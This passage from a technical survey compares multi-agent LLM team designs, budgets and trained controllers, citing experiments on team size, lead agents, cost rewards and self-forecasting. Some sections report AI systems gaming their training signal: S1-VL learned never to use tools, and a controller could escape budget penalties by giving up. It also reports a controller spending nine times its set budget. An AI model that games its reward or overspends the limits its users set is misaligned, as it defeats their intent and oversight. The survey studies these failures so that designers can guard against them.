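where μₖ and σₖ describe the scores of teams of that size. Separate agents are the case k = 1. One big team is the case k = B, where the second term is zero because a single attempt gains nothing from variation.

Raising the mean raises the expected best result by the same amount at any budget, while adding attempts raises it only slowly. Going from 100 attempts to ten lowers a_N by 0.97. If teams of ten vary as much as single agents do, a budget of 100 agents is better used on teams when a team's mean is more than 0.97σ above a single agent's. The required gain is 1.30σ at a budget of 20 agents and 0.73σ at 1,000. The square-root formula overstates a_N (it gives 2.15 for ten attempts), so exact values are better when the number of attempts is small.

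One of the paper's tasks, Graph Node Classification, asks agents to write a program that labels the points of a network. A single agent averaged 52.1 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For 100 agents, the model predicts

The estimate for the best of 100 separate agents is 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7, and the estimate for the best of ten teams is 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1.

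The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. The teams' mean was 26.9 points higher than the single agents', or 2.3 times the single agents' standard deviation. A lead of 1.4 standard deviations would have been enough to break even. That threshold is above 0.97 because the teams' scores varied less.

### Ten teams of ten

Wang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks, including writing fast code for graphics processors, completing a formal proof and locating the source of groundwater pollution. On each task, they ran about 100 agents working alone and ten or eleven teams of ten, all using the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Each agent worked for 12 hours (six on one task) in its own copy of the environment, and on most tasks it could have its work scored along the way. Teammates could post results and read each other's notes on a shared forum, but nobody assigned roles or work.

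At a budget of 100 agents, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Six of the tasks are listed below, with gains as percentages of the separate agents' score.

| Task | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carleson (formal proof) | 19.0 | 54.8 | +222.7% | +187.7% |
| KDA Chunk Forward (graphics code) | 11.83 | 16.54 | +0.8% | +39.8% |
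| Borden (groundwater) | 89.3 | 109.0 | +10.5% | +22.1% |
| Graph Node Classification | 81.5 | 95.1 | +12.7% | +17.0% |
| Ad Placement | 77.3 | 77.8 | −28.0% | +0.7% |
| Kimi-Linear Decode (graphics code) | 2.36 | 2.16 | −7.2% | −7.9% |

The average gain over all 12 tasks was 27%, but only about 12% without the proof task. Each task had only about ten team runs, so the "best of ten teams" is close to a single result, and another ten teams might score quite differently.

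The model correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. It failed where scores were far from a bell curve. On Ad Placement, some failed runs with very low scores inflated the standard deviation, so the model predicted that the best of 100 agents would score about 107 on a test with a maximum score of 100. On KDA Chunk Forward, single agents' scores clustered just below a ceiling near 12. The model predicted about 15.5 for the best of them, so it missed most of the teams' advantage. A best-of-N prediction depends mostly on the shape of the top of the distribution, and failed runs give little information about it.

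Wang and colleagues compared one team of 100 agents with ten teams of ten on four tasks, and the large team did 8% to 30% worse on all of them. On two of the tasks, it also did worse than the best of 100 separate agents. Copying is a likely reason. In one nine-agent run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes, which helps a small team but can leave a large one exploring a single idea. The evidence on large teams is limited. Each task had one or two runs of 100 agents, and the forum index showed those agents only the newest 100 posts and any they hadn't read.

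The best team size was ten on three of the four tasks and 50 on Graph Node Classification, where both teams of 50 reached the maximum score. With only 20 to 30 agents, teams of two to six did best on several tasks. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort also divided its agents into groups, and for much of the run they could message only their own group.

Part of the teams' advantage comes from what agents tell each other. A single team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) reports a larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games. A team of three solved as many games as 13 separate agents, and a team of five matched 33, although the teams gained only after an initial coordination overhead.

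Wang and colleagues held the number of agents and their hours equal, but not their tokens. Team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as separate agents, depending on the task. If they used twice as many, the same tokens could run 200 separate agents. On Graph Node Classification, that would raise the separate agents' predicted best from 81.7 to 84.5, still well below the teams' 92.1. On tasks where the teams led by 1% or 2%, the same adjustment could easily reverse the result.

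Teams also helped less with a stronger model. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams beat separate agents at every budget on three of them. On the other five, the two either tied or separate agents led at some or all budgets. On tasks that were easy for the model, a single agent already had a high mean and a small spread, so a team had little to add.

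### Longer sessions and stronger models

A designer could also let each agent work for longer. On Graph Node Classification, single agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. With 120 agent-hours, a designer can run 20 agents for six hours or ten for twelve. The longer runs are worth it only if they raise the mean by about 3.4 points, and here they raised it by 0.7.

Two agents sharing a forum for six hours averaged 57.4, but the better of two separate six-hour agents averaged 57.6, so at this size the gain came from having a second attempt. All of these six-hour scores were taken halfway through 12-hour runs, and an agent that knew it had only six hours might have worked differently.

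Using a stronger model is another way to raise the mean. Wang and colleagues compared their teams with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at equal dollar cost, on the eight tasks where they had at least five runs of it. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the best Qwen team scored higher on four of the eight. GPT-5.6 Sol started from a higher score, but its runs varied little, so running it again added little.

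### Coding teams with a lead

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, studied teams in which a lead agent can create up to five workers, each of which sees only the assignment the lead gives it. Their main test was ProgramBench, which has 200 tasks. In each task, the agents get a program they can run but not read, along with its documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the result.

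Teams beat a lone agent but cost three to seven times as much. The size of the gain depended on what the workers did. In the table, the lead is always GPT-5.6 Sol, which waits for its workers to finish. The workers are copies of either Sol or Luna, a much cheaper model from the same family.

| Workers do | Score with Sol workers | Cost per task | Score with Luna workers | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
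| Nothing (lead works alone) | 57.7 | $0.38 | 57.7 | $0.38 |
| Planning | 63.4 | $1.12 | 60.1 | $0.40 |
| Implementation | 59.6 | $0.78 | 56.4 | $0.43 |
| Verification | 60.0 | $1.07 | 58.7 | $0.44 |
| All three | 63.1 | $2.29 | 56.9 | $0.52 |

With Sol workers, delegating only the planning scored as well as delegating everything and cost half as much. Planning on ProgramBench mostly means running an unknown program with different inputs to find out what it does, and several workers can do that at once without interfering with each other.

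Planners can also be cheap, because they only gather information for the lead to act on. In teams whose lead kept working while the planners ran, Sol planners added 5.9 points for $0.86 per task. Luna planners added 2.8 points for $0.12, which is 47.5% of the gain for 13.9% of the added cost. Teams with Luna implementers scored lower than the lead working alone, because the lead had to build on weaker code.

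Planning was also the only stage that kept improving as the team grew. Sixteen Luna planners scored 2.2 points higher than two, and ran the mystery program 109 times instead of 15. Beyond four workers, more implementers or verifiers didn't help. With sixteen implementers, Luna wrote 85% of the code changes instead of 54%, while the lead's final check stayed the same size.

A Sol lead with 16 Luna planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team of about five agents and cost 70% less. That all-Sol team delegated all three stages and cost $2.55 per task. An all-Sol team that delegated only planning scored slightly higher and cost $1.24 per task. Compared with that team, the mixed team cost about 40% less and scored about 1.8 points lower, which is still a good trade.

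The study doesn't compare teams with several lone attempts at the same cost, but the mean-and-spread model gives a rough estimate of the result. Two runs by the lone agent on the same task differed by 6.6 points on average. If scores are roughly normal, keeping the best of three runs would add about 5 points, for a score near 62.7 at $1.14. The Sol planning team scored 63.4 at $1.12. Picking the best run would require a reliable check. The real tests are hidden, but an agent can compare each attempt's output with the original program's.

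### When implementation is the better stage

On a second test, Commit0-Lite, delegating implementation was the most effective single-stage choice in eight of ten settings, and planning was never clearly best. In its 16 tasks, agents rebuild Python libraries, starting from the file layout, empty functions to fill in and the full set of unit tests. The layout already serves as a plan, and checking with the tests takes little compute. The remaining work is writing many separate functions, which is easy to divide among workers.

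This evidence is weaker than the ProgramBench results because each setting had only one run and Sol already scored perfectly on 12 of the 16 libraries. It still suggests assigning workers to whatever part of the task the materials leave undone, a rule that a designer can apply before running anything.

### Why a manager hurt in one study and helped in the other

Wang and colleagues also tried teams in which a manager agent assigned work to nine others. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn about each other's findings only through it. On the three tasks with reported results, these teams scored below both forum teams and separate agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average forum team scored 76.5.

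Much of the disagreement with the coding study comes from the different baselines. Samway and colleagues compared a managed team with one agent that had a much smaller budget, while Wang and colleagues compared a managed team with ten separate agents working for the same time. A managed team can beat one agent and still lose to the best of ten. Samway and colleagues didn't test a team without a lead.

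The tasks also reward different kinds of cooperation. On the groundwater task, every agent can submit its own answer, and a useful discovery is a handful of numbers that another agent can use within minutes. A ProgramBench solution is one program whose parts have to fit together, and a lead that writes it all can make sure they do. The lead in the best ProgramBench teams also had little to manage, since it sent out its planners all at once, collected their reports and wrote the code itself, in a run that took about five minutes. The manager in the 12-hour runs had to keep nine workers busy the whole time.

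The manager's model may also matter. Samway and colleagues found that a team's score depended heavily on how capable its lead was. Teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about twice as much as one Haiku agent and did no better. A 27-billion-parameter manager might therefore do worse than Sol would. Neither study varied both the manager's model and the task, so it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

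### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of steps, then ran 260 combinations of model, structure and test. The table gives the single agents' average score and the range of results across four team structures, as a percentage of that score.

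| Test | Single agent | Teams compared with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | 57% to 81% better |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 35% worse to 9% better |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 11% worse to 6% better |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 19% worse to 2% better |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 2% to 15% worse |
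| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 39% to 70% worse |

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. Financial research suits a team because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. Crafting an item in Minecraft may take three steps that have to happen in order. A team used up its steps assigning one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

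Teams with a lead and teams whose members read each other's work scored about the same on financial research, at 63.1% and 60.9%. The 70% loss on PlanCraft came from agents that worked separately. The system joined their outputs instead of picking the best one, so the loss isn't evidence against best-of-N.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents this as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and test on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though each combination used only 20 tasks. Even when a single agent scores below 45%, a team may not help, as the Terminal-Bench results show. The rule fits the mean-and-spread model, since a team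 has less room to raise the mean when a single agent already scores well.

The systems also did unequal amounts of work under the step limit. A single agent stopped after 7.2 turns on average, while a team with a lead took 27.7. The gain on financial research might therefore shrink if the single agent could use its remaining allowance for further attempts.

### Choosing a team size from pilot runs

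A designer can estimate means and spreads from a few pilot runs before committing the rest of the budget.

1. Run about ten single agents and three to five teams of one or two sizes, and record each run's score and cost. The pilot counts toward the budget, but its results are real attempts, and the scorer can still pick one of them at the end.
2. Calculate the mean, the standard deviation and the average cost for each kind of attempt.
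3. For each kind, work out how many attempts the whole budget would pay for, and calculate μ + σ × a_N.
4. Check the prediction against the recorded scores. If it is above the highest possible score, or if several runs failed outright, estimate the best of N directly by averaging the best score over every group of N recorded runs. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the best of one averages 5.4 and the best of two averages 7.1. This works only for N up to the number of recorded runs.
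5. Put the rest of the budget into the option with the highest estimate, in batches, and update the estimates after each batch.

The answer can change with the budget. On the groundwater task, a single agent averaged 49.1 (standard deviation 18.9) and a team of ten averaged 76.5 (standard deviation 19.5).

| Budget | Separate agents, predicted | Separate agents, measured | Teams of ten, predicted | Teams of ten, measured |
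| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 agents | 78.2 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| 50 agents | 91.6 | 87.9 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| 100 agents | 96.5 | 89.3 | 106.5 | 109.0 |

With ten agents, the designer should run them separately. With 50 or more, teams are better.

A small pilot can show whether a team or separate agents will do better only if the difference between them is large. On Graph Node Classification, they differ by about 10 points at a budget of 100 agents. Running three pilot teams would give the team's mean to within about 5 points, which is usually enough to choose correctly. On Kimi-Linear Decode, the predicted difference is 0.18, and three teams would leave an uncertainty of about 0.37. When the uncertainty is larger than the difference, separate agents are the sensible default because they are simpler to run and any number can start at a time. By contrast, a team of 100 on one of the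 graphics tasks needed 140 high-end processors at once for 12 hours.

The same calculation works for other kinds of attempt, such as a longer session, a stronger model or a lead with low-compute planners, once the designer has measured the mean, spread and compute use of each. The calculation requires a scorer. Without one, the designer has to choose among finished programs or proofs using the weaker methods for combining answers, and extra attempts will help less than the formula predicts.

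## Training a controller to make the choices

A designer who writes rules by hand needs separate rules for which agents to run, what they read and when to stop, and changing one rule can make the others work less well. The designer can instead train a controller to make all of these choices. The controller is trained on questions with known answers, usually by reinforcement learning. It tries different choices, a program scores the results, and each update makes the choices that led to better results more likely.

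### One question under a budget

*MeterRouter* (November 2026) trains a small neural network to build a team of up to five agents, one at a time, within a dollar budget that the user sets for each question. The agents can run on three open models, which are, from cheapest to most expensive, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M3. Each step goes as follows:

1. Once at least one agent has answered, the controller decides whether to stop. If it stops, the last agent's answer is the final one.
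2. Otherwise it picks a role for the next agent, such as solver or inspector.
3. A fixed formula removes every model that the remaining money can't pay for, and the controller picks one of the others.
4. The controller decides which earlier answers the new agent will read.
5. A second formula converts the remaining money into a limit on the length of the agent's output.
6. The agent runs, and the system subtracts the actual bill from the budget.

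This example uses the paper's prices and formulas with invented answer lengths. The budget is half a cent, or 5,000 millionths of a dollar. The controller starts with a solver on gpt-oss-120b, which costs 0.15 millionths per input token and 0.595 per output token. The system sets aside 190 millionths for the prompt, so the solver may write up to about 8,080 tokens. It reads 300 tokens and writes 6,500, which costs 3,912 millionths and leaves 1,088.

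When the controller decides to add an inspector, the system checks which models fit the budget by assuming that the inspector will read everything written so far and write at least 256 tokens.

| Model | Least the call could cost | Longest answer the money allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1,393 | Removed from the list |
| gpt-oss-120b | 695 | About 1,130 tokens |
| gpt-oss-20b | 266 | About 4,850 tokens |

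The controller must now choose between a stronger model that may be cut off mid-answer and a weaker one with room to finish. Suppose it picks gpt-oss-20b, and the inspector reads 1,200 tokens and writes 2,000, using 452 of the budget. The controller then stops with 636 left and returns the inspector's answer.

The estimates are deliberately high, assuming about twice as many input tokens as a prompt usually contains, so some money often goes unused. If the inspector had not read the solver's answer, the system would also have reserved enough money for a third agent to combine their answers.

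The controller's input consists of the question, the roles and models used so far, which agents read which others' output, and the token counts and costs. It doesn't include what the agents write, so the controller can't detect whether two answers agree. The best plan in the earlier three-call example depended on that information.

### The utility and the two training stages

Training scores each run by its utility,

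U = S − 0.05 × C ÷ B

where S is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the money spent and B is the budget. Using the whole budget costs 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 points. The price of compute also depends on the budget. Spending a tenth of a cent costs 0.05 under a budget of a tenth of a cent, but only 0.001 under a budget of five cents. A user who raises the limit therefore also lowers the price that the controller puts on each call.

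The first training stage is imitation. For 200 training questions per benchmark, the researchers run 14 fixed layouts with random roles, from a single agent to five agents that each read the output of all earlier ones. For each of several budgets, they then find the layout within budget that had the highest average utility, which takes no new calls because the compute use is already recorded. The controller learns to copy that layout. This stage teaches it when to stop, which roles to use and which earlier outputs each agent should read, but not how to choose models, because every agent uses gpt-oss-120b.

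The second stage is reinforcement learning. Each question gets a random budget between 0.1 and 5 cents, and the controller builds eight teams within that budget. If five of the eight teams are right, the average utility is about 0.6. The update then makes the choices behind the five right answers more likely, with a slightly larger increase for the cheaper ones, and the choices behind the three wrong answers less likely. Without this stage, the controller picks models at random, and average accuracy drops from 66.7% to 57.3% at the same cost.

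### Results and the missing baseline

The averages below cover 3,654 test questions from five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. MasRouter is an earlier trained controller that picks its layout from a fixed catalog.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step-by-step call to gpt-oss-120b | 63.0% | $0.0018 |
| MeterRouter, budget of $0.005 | 61.4% | $0.0020 |
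| MeterRouter, budget of $0.05 | 66.7% | $0.0026 |
| Debate among copies of gpt-oss-120b | 66.7% | $0.0101 |
| MasRouter | 66.8% | $0.0142 |

The saving over MasRouter is large, and the 0.1-point accuracy gap is too small to be meaningful, since the standard deviation across training runs was 1.4 to 2.9 points on individual benchmarks. But under the tighter budget, the controller did slightly worse than a single call that cost slightly less. The single calls had no cost cap, so some may have gone over half a cent.

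At every budget tested, at least 99.98% of questions stayed within it. The two fixed formulas guarantee this, so a designer could add them to any system without training anything. They reduce accuracy somewhat at small budgets, because the output limit can cut off the final answer, which then counts as wrong. This happened on 16.9% of questions at budgets of $0.001 to $0.004 and on almost none at $0.05.

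The controller used larger budgets differently on different tests. On Omni-MATH-2, a mathematics test, it used gpt-oss-120b for about 92% of agents at every budget, but the average team grew from 1.2 agents at $0.005 to 3.1 at $0.05. On MMLU-Pro the team stayed at about 1.4 agents, and the share running on MiniMax-M3 rose from 59% at $0.001 to 93% at $0.005. The larger budget helped on medium and hard mathematics problems but only a little on easy ones.

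*MeterRouter*'s main table has no vote over independent samples at equal cost. For $0.0026 a question, a designer could buy a vote over 15 answers from gpt-oss-20b, or three gpt-oss-120b calls on about a fifth of questions and one on the rest. A cascade that calls a second model only when the first answers disagree would also fit this budget. Without these baselines, we can't tell whether the 3.7-point lead over a single call comes from well-chosen teams or just from extra attempts. Under PACE's rule, the lead is undecided because the single call cost less.

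One experiment in *MeterRouter* suggests that the gain comes mainly from model choice. When the controller could use only gpt-oss-120b, it scored 63.5%, half a point above a single call to that model at a similar cost. *MeterRouter* credits most of the gain to building the team, because forcing every team into a chain lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. But a chain is a weak baseline, since a chain of gpt-oss-120b agents scored 59.3%, which is worse than one call. Part of what the controller learned was therefore to leave agents out.

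### Other trained controllers

Jin, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System*, trained a language model as the controller. Qwen2.5-7B reads a mathematics problem and either solves it or sends questions to GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 or o3. The prompt says whether the budget is low, medium or high. A right answer within budget earns 1, and anything else earns 0. On 500 competition problems, the results were:

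| Setting | Budget per question | Actual cost per question | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $0.001 | $0.0093 | 90.0% |
| Medium | $0.006 | $0.0125 | 94.0% |
| High | $1,000 (in effect, none) | $0.0117 | 95.8% |
| o3 alone | None | $0.0113 | 93.8% |

The high setting beat o3 by two points for 4% more money. The low setting cost nine times its budget on average, and the medium setting cost more than the high one. The reward partly explains this. On a problem the cheap models can't solve, the controller earns 0 whether it stays within budget or overspends, so it loses nothing by calling o3. In a simpler version with only o3 available, the controller obeyed a low-budget prompt that banned outside calls, but there it was following a fixed rule in the prompt.

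*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a controller that reads the work so far to pick the next agent, which MeterRouter can't do. The controller can also end the run. Its reward is the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for each step, and the penalty is larger for later steps. With a pool of large models, training raised the average score on four tests from 68.9 to 77.3. Token use fell, mostly because the controller learned to stop sooner. With small models the score hardly changed (62.7 to 63.2), and the savings came from picking agents that use less compute.

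When every agent ran on Llama 3.1 405B, the trained system scored 76.0% on MMLU-Pro, the same as a single call to that model. It did better on GSM-Hard, 61.0% against 13.5%, but its agents could run code. Dang and colleagues didn't include voting as a baseline. Their controller started from a 70-billion-parameter model, so the total compute should include the controller's.

Zhou and colleagues use Laya, the small general-purpose model described earlier, as the controller without training it. When they gave most of the same decisions to GPT-4o-mini instead, the system used four times as many GPT tokens and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. In their main comparison, their system scored 94.0% and a vote over samples from one model scored 91.9%, but they report no token count for the vote.

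### Rewards that teach an agent to keep to any budget

Lamb and colleagues train the working agent itself, with no separate controller. They draw a different budget for each training run, so one trained model can handle many limits. They compared eleven training objectives, including one that ignores the budget. The table shows how five of them treat a run that exceeds its budget. The last column shows how far each objective's success rate within budget fell below the best one's, averaged over budgets and tests.

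| Treatment of an overspending run | Average gap to the best reward |
| --- | --- |
| Subtract one penalty for how often the agent overspends at that budget and another for how far this run went over | 2.9 points |
| Score it 0 | 3.3 points |
| Subtract a penalty that grows smoothly with the overspending | 3.8 points |
| Score it −1 | 6.0 points |
| Cut it off at the limit during training | 7.6 points |

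Jin and colleagues also scored overspent runs 0. The rule worked well here, probably because these agents saw exact figures for what they had left, while the earlier controller saw only a word such as "low". The −1 penalty generally produced the agents that kept to the budget most reliably, but they solved fewer tasks within budget, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit. Cutting runs off worked less well than letting them finish and scoring them 0, because a finished run also teaches the agent which later actions to avoid.

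Agents trained with budget rewards made more tool calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with a limit of ten steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 with a limit of 32. An agent trained without budget rewards made about one call per step at any limit. The adjustment to the budget carried over to budgets not used in training and to a new set of personal-assistant tasks. Each kind of budget (steps, tool calls or tokens) still needed its own trained model. No reward made the agents comply perfectly, so something outside the agent still has to enforce a hard cap.

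### How a cost term goes wrong

Stopping early saves compute on every question, while extra work improves the answer on only some, so a controller can easily learn to do too little. *S1-VL* (2026) is a model that reasons about scientific images and can crop them with a tool. Its training at first gave full marks for tool use to answers that used no tools, and the model learned never to use any. The corrected score gives nothing for zero calls, full marks for one and less for each call after that. This fixed the problem, but it also rewards one call on questions that need none. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong tool penalties early in training can also teach a model not to use tools, because it has no chance to learn when they help.

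A penalty for going over budget has a similar loophole, since a controller can avoid it by giving up. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore penalizes a wrong answer for either exceeding the budget or leaving some of it unused, and a right answer only for exceeding it. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) instead gives a bonus for unused budget only when the answer is right. For example, a right answer that uses 20% of the budget earns 0.8 on this part of the reward.

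### Whether models can predict their own spending

Budgeting would be easier if agents could forecast what they still need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The researchers recorded each model working without a limit, then replayed the record and, at each turn, asked the same model to give a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repair and running a simulated warehouse.

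The forecasts were poor. On software repair, the ranges contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. On runs that ended in failure, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. A model's skill at a task was only weakly related to how accurately it forecast the resources the task would use. All five models now have successors, which may do better.

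Even a late warning saves tokens. Stopping whenever the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most tokens and raised the most false alarms.

Training improved the model's yes-or-no judgment of feasibility more than its cost ranges. On the box-pushing puzzles, training on examples alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Adding reinforcement learning brought the share of ranges that contained the true cost to 47%, up from 10.5% before any training. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely, with the model either declaring everything impossible or writing answers in an invalid format. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their reward on another.

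On the warehouse task, extrapolating from past spending often forecast the remaining cost as well as the models did. For example, if the first four of twelve turns cost $400, the forecast for the other eight is $800. A controller is therefore better off tracking actual spending, as MeterRouter does, than asking its agents how much they will need.

### Trained controllers against fixed rules

Training a controller can be cheap if the agents are cheap to run. The 14 layouts in the imitation stage of *MeterRouter* contain 52 agents, so running each once on 200 questions takes 10,400 calls, or roughly $20 at the measured price of a gpt-oss-120b call. Jin and colleagues ran 200 training steps on batches of 512. If each batch means 512 paid runs at about a cent each, the runs cost around $1,000 in total, plus the use of eight high-end processors. A controller that cost $1,000 to train and saves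 a tenth of a cent per question recovers its training cost after a million questions. Both systems also need training questions that a program can grade, which many designers don't have.

A controller needs more training when models or prices change. *MeterRouter* repeated both training stages to add a fourth model. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the mathematics test and 2.5 on a reasoning test, which is little more than the usual variation between training runs. To make the controller respond to prices, *MeterRouter* trained it with gpt-oss-120b at a tenth of its normal price, at its normal price and at ten times that price. The trained controller used the model first on 92% of MMLU-Pro questions at the lowest price and on none at the highest. But at normal prices this version scored 68.2%, about 15 points below the ordinary one, and saved only about $0.0015 a question. At that budget, the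 controller's utility function counts that saving as equal to 0.15 points of accuracy, so the training had settled on a bad policy.

A simple lookup rule is easier to update. It finds the logged questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. Adding a model means running it on the logged questions, and changing a price means editing one number. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that this rule did about as well as trained routers on five benchmarks, including hard questions. In *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025), the rule lost 2.63 points when the test questions differed from the logged ones, while more complex routers lost 6.67. The rule needs a log of similar questions. These studies also used it only to pick a single model, so they don't show whether it could choose a team of models.

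Fixed rules are also easier to inspect. Anyone can see that "two calls, and a third if they disagree" never makes more than three calls. A trained controller chooses using probabilities from a neural network, so MeterRouter may build different teams for the same question on different runs. A designer has to check the logs to learn how the controller behaves, as with the low setting that used nine times its budget.

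A fixed rule is better when there are few questions, when no program can grade the answers, when models or prices change faster than the designer can retrain the controller, or when someone must approve how the system spends money. It is also better when one model is the best on nearly every kind of question, since a controller has little to choose between. Training makes more sense for a service that handles many similar questions with checkable answers, has several models with different strengths, and lets each user set a budget. Even then, the designer should keep the affordability check and the output limit as fixed formulas, and adopt the trained controller only if it beats the best fixed rule on new questions at the same average cost.
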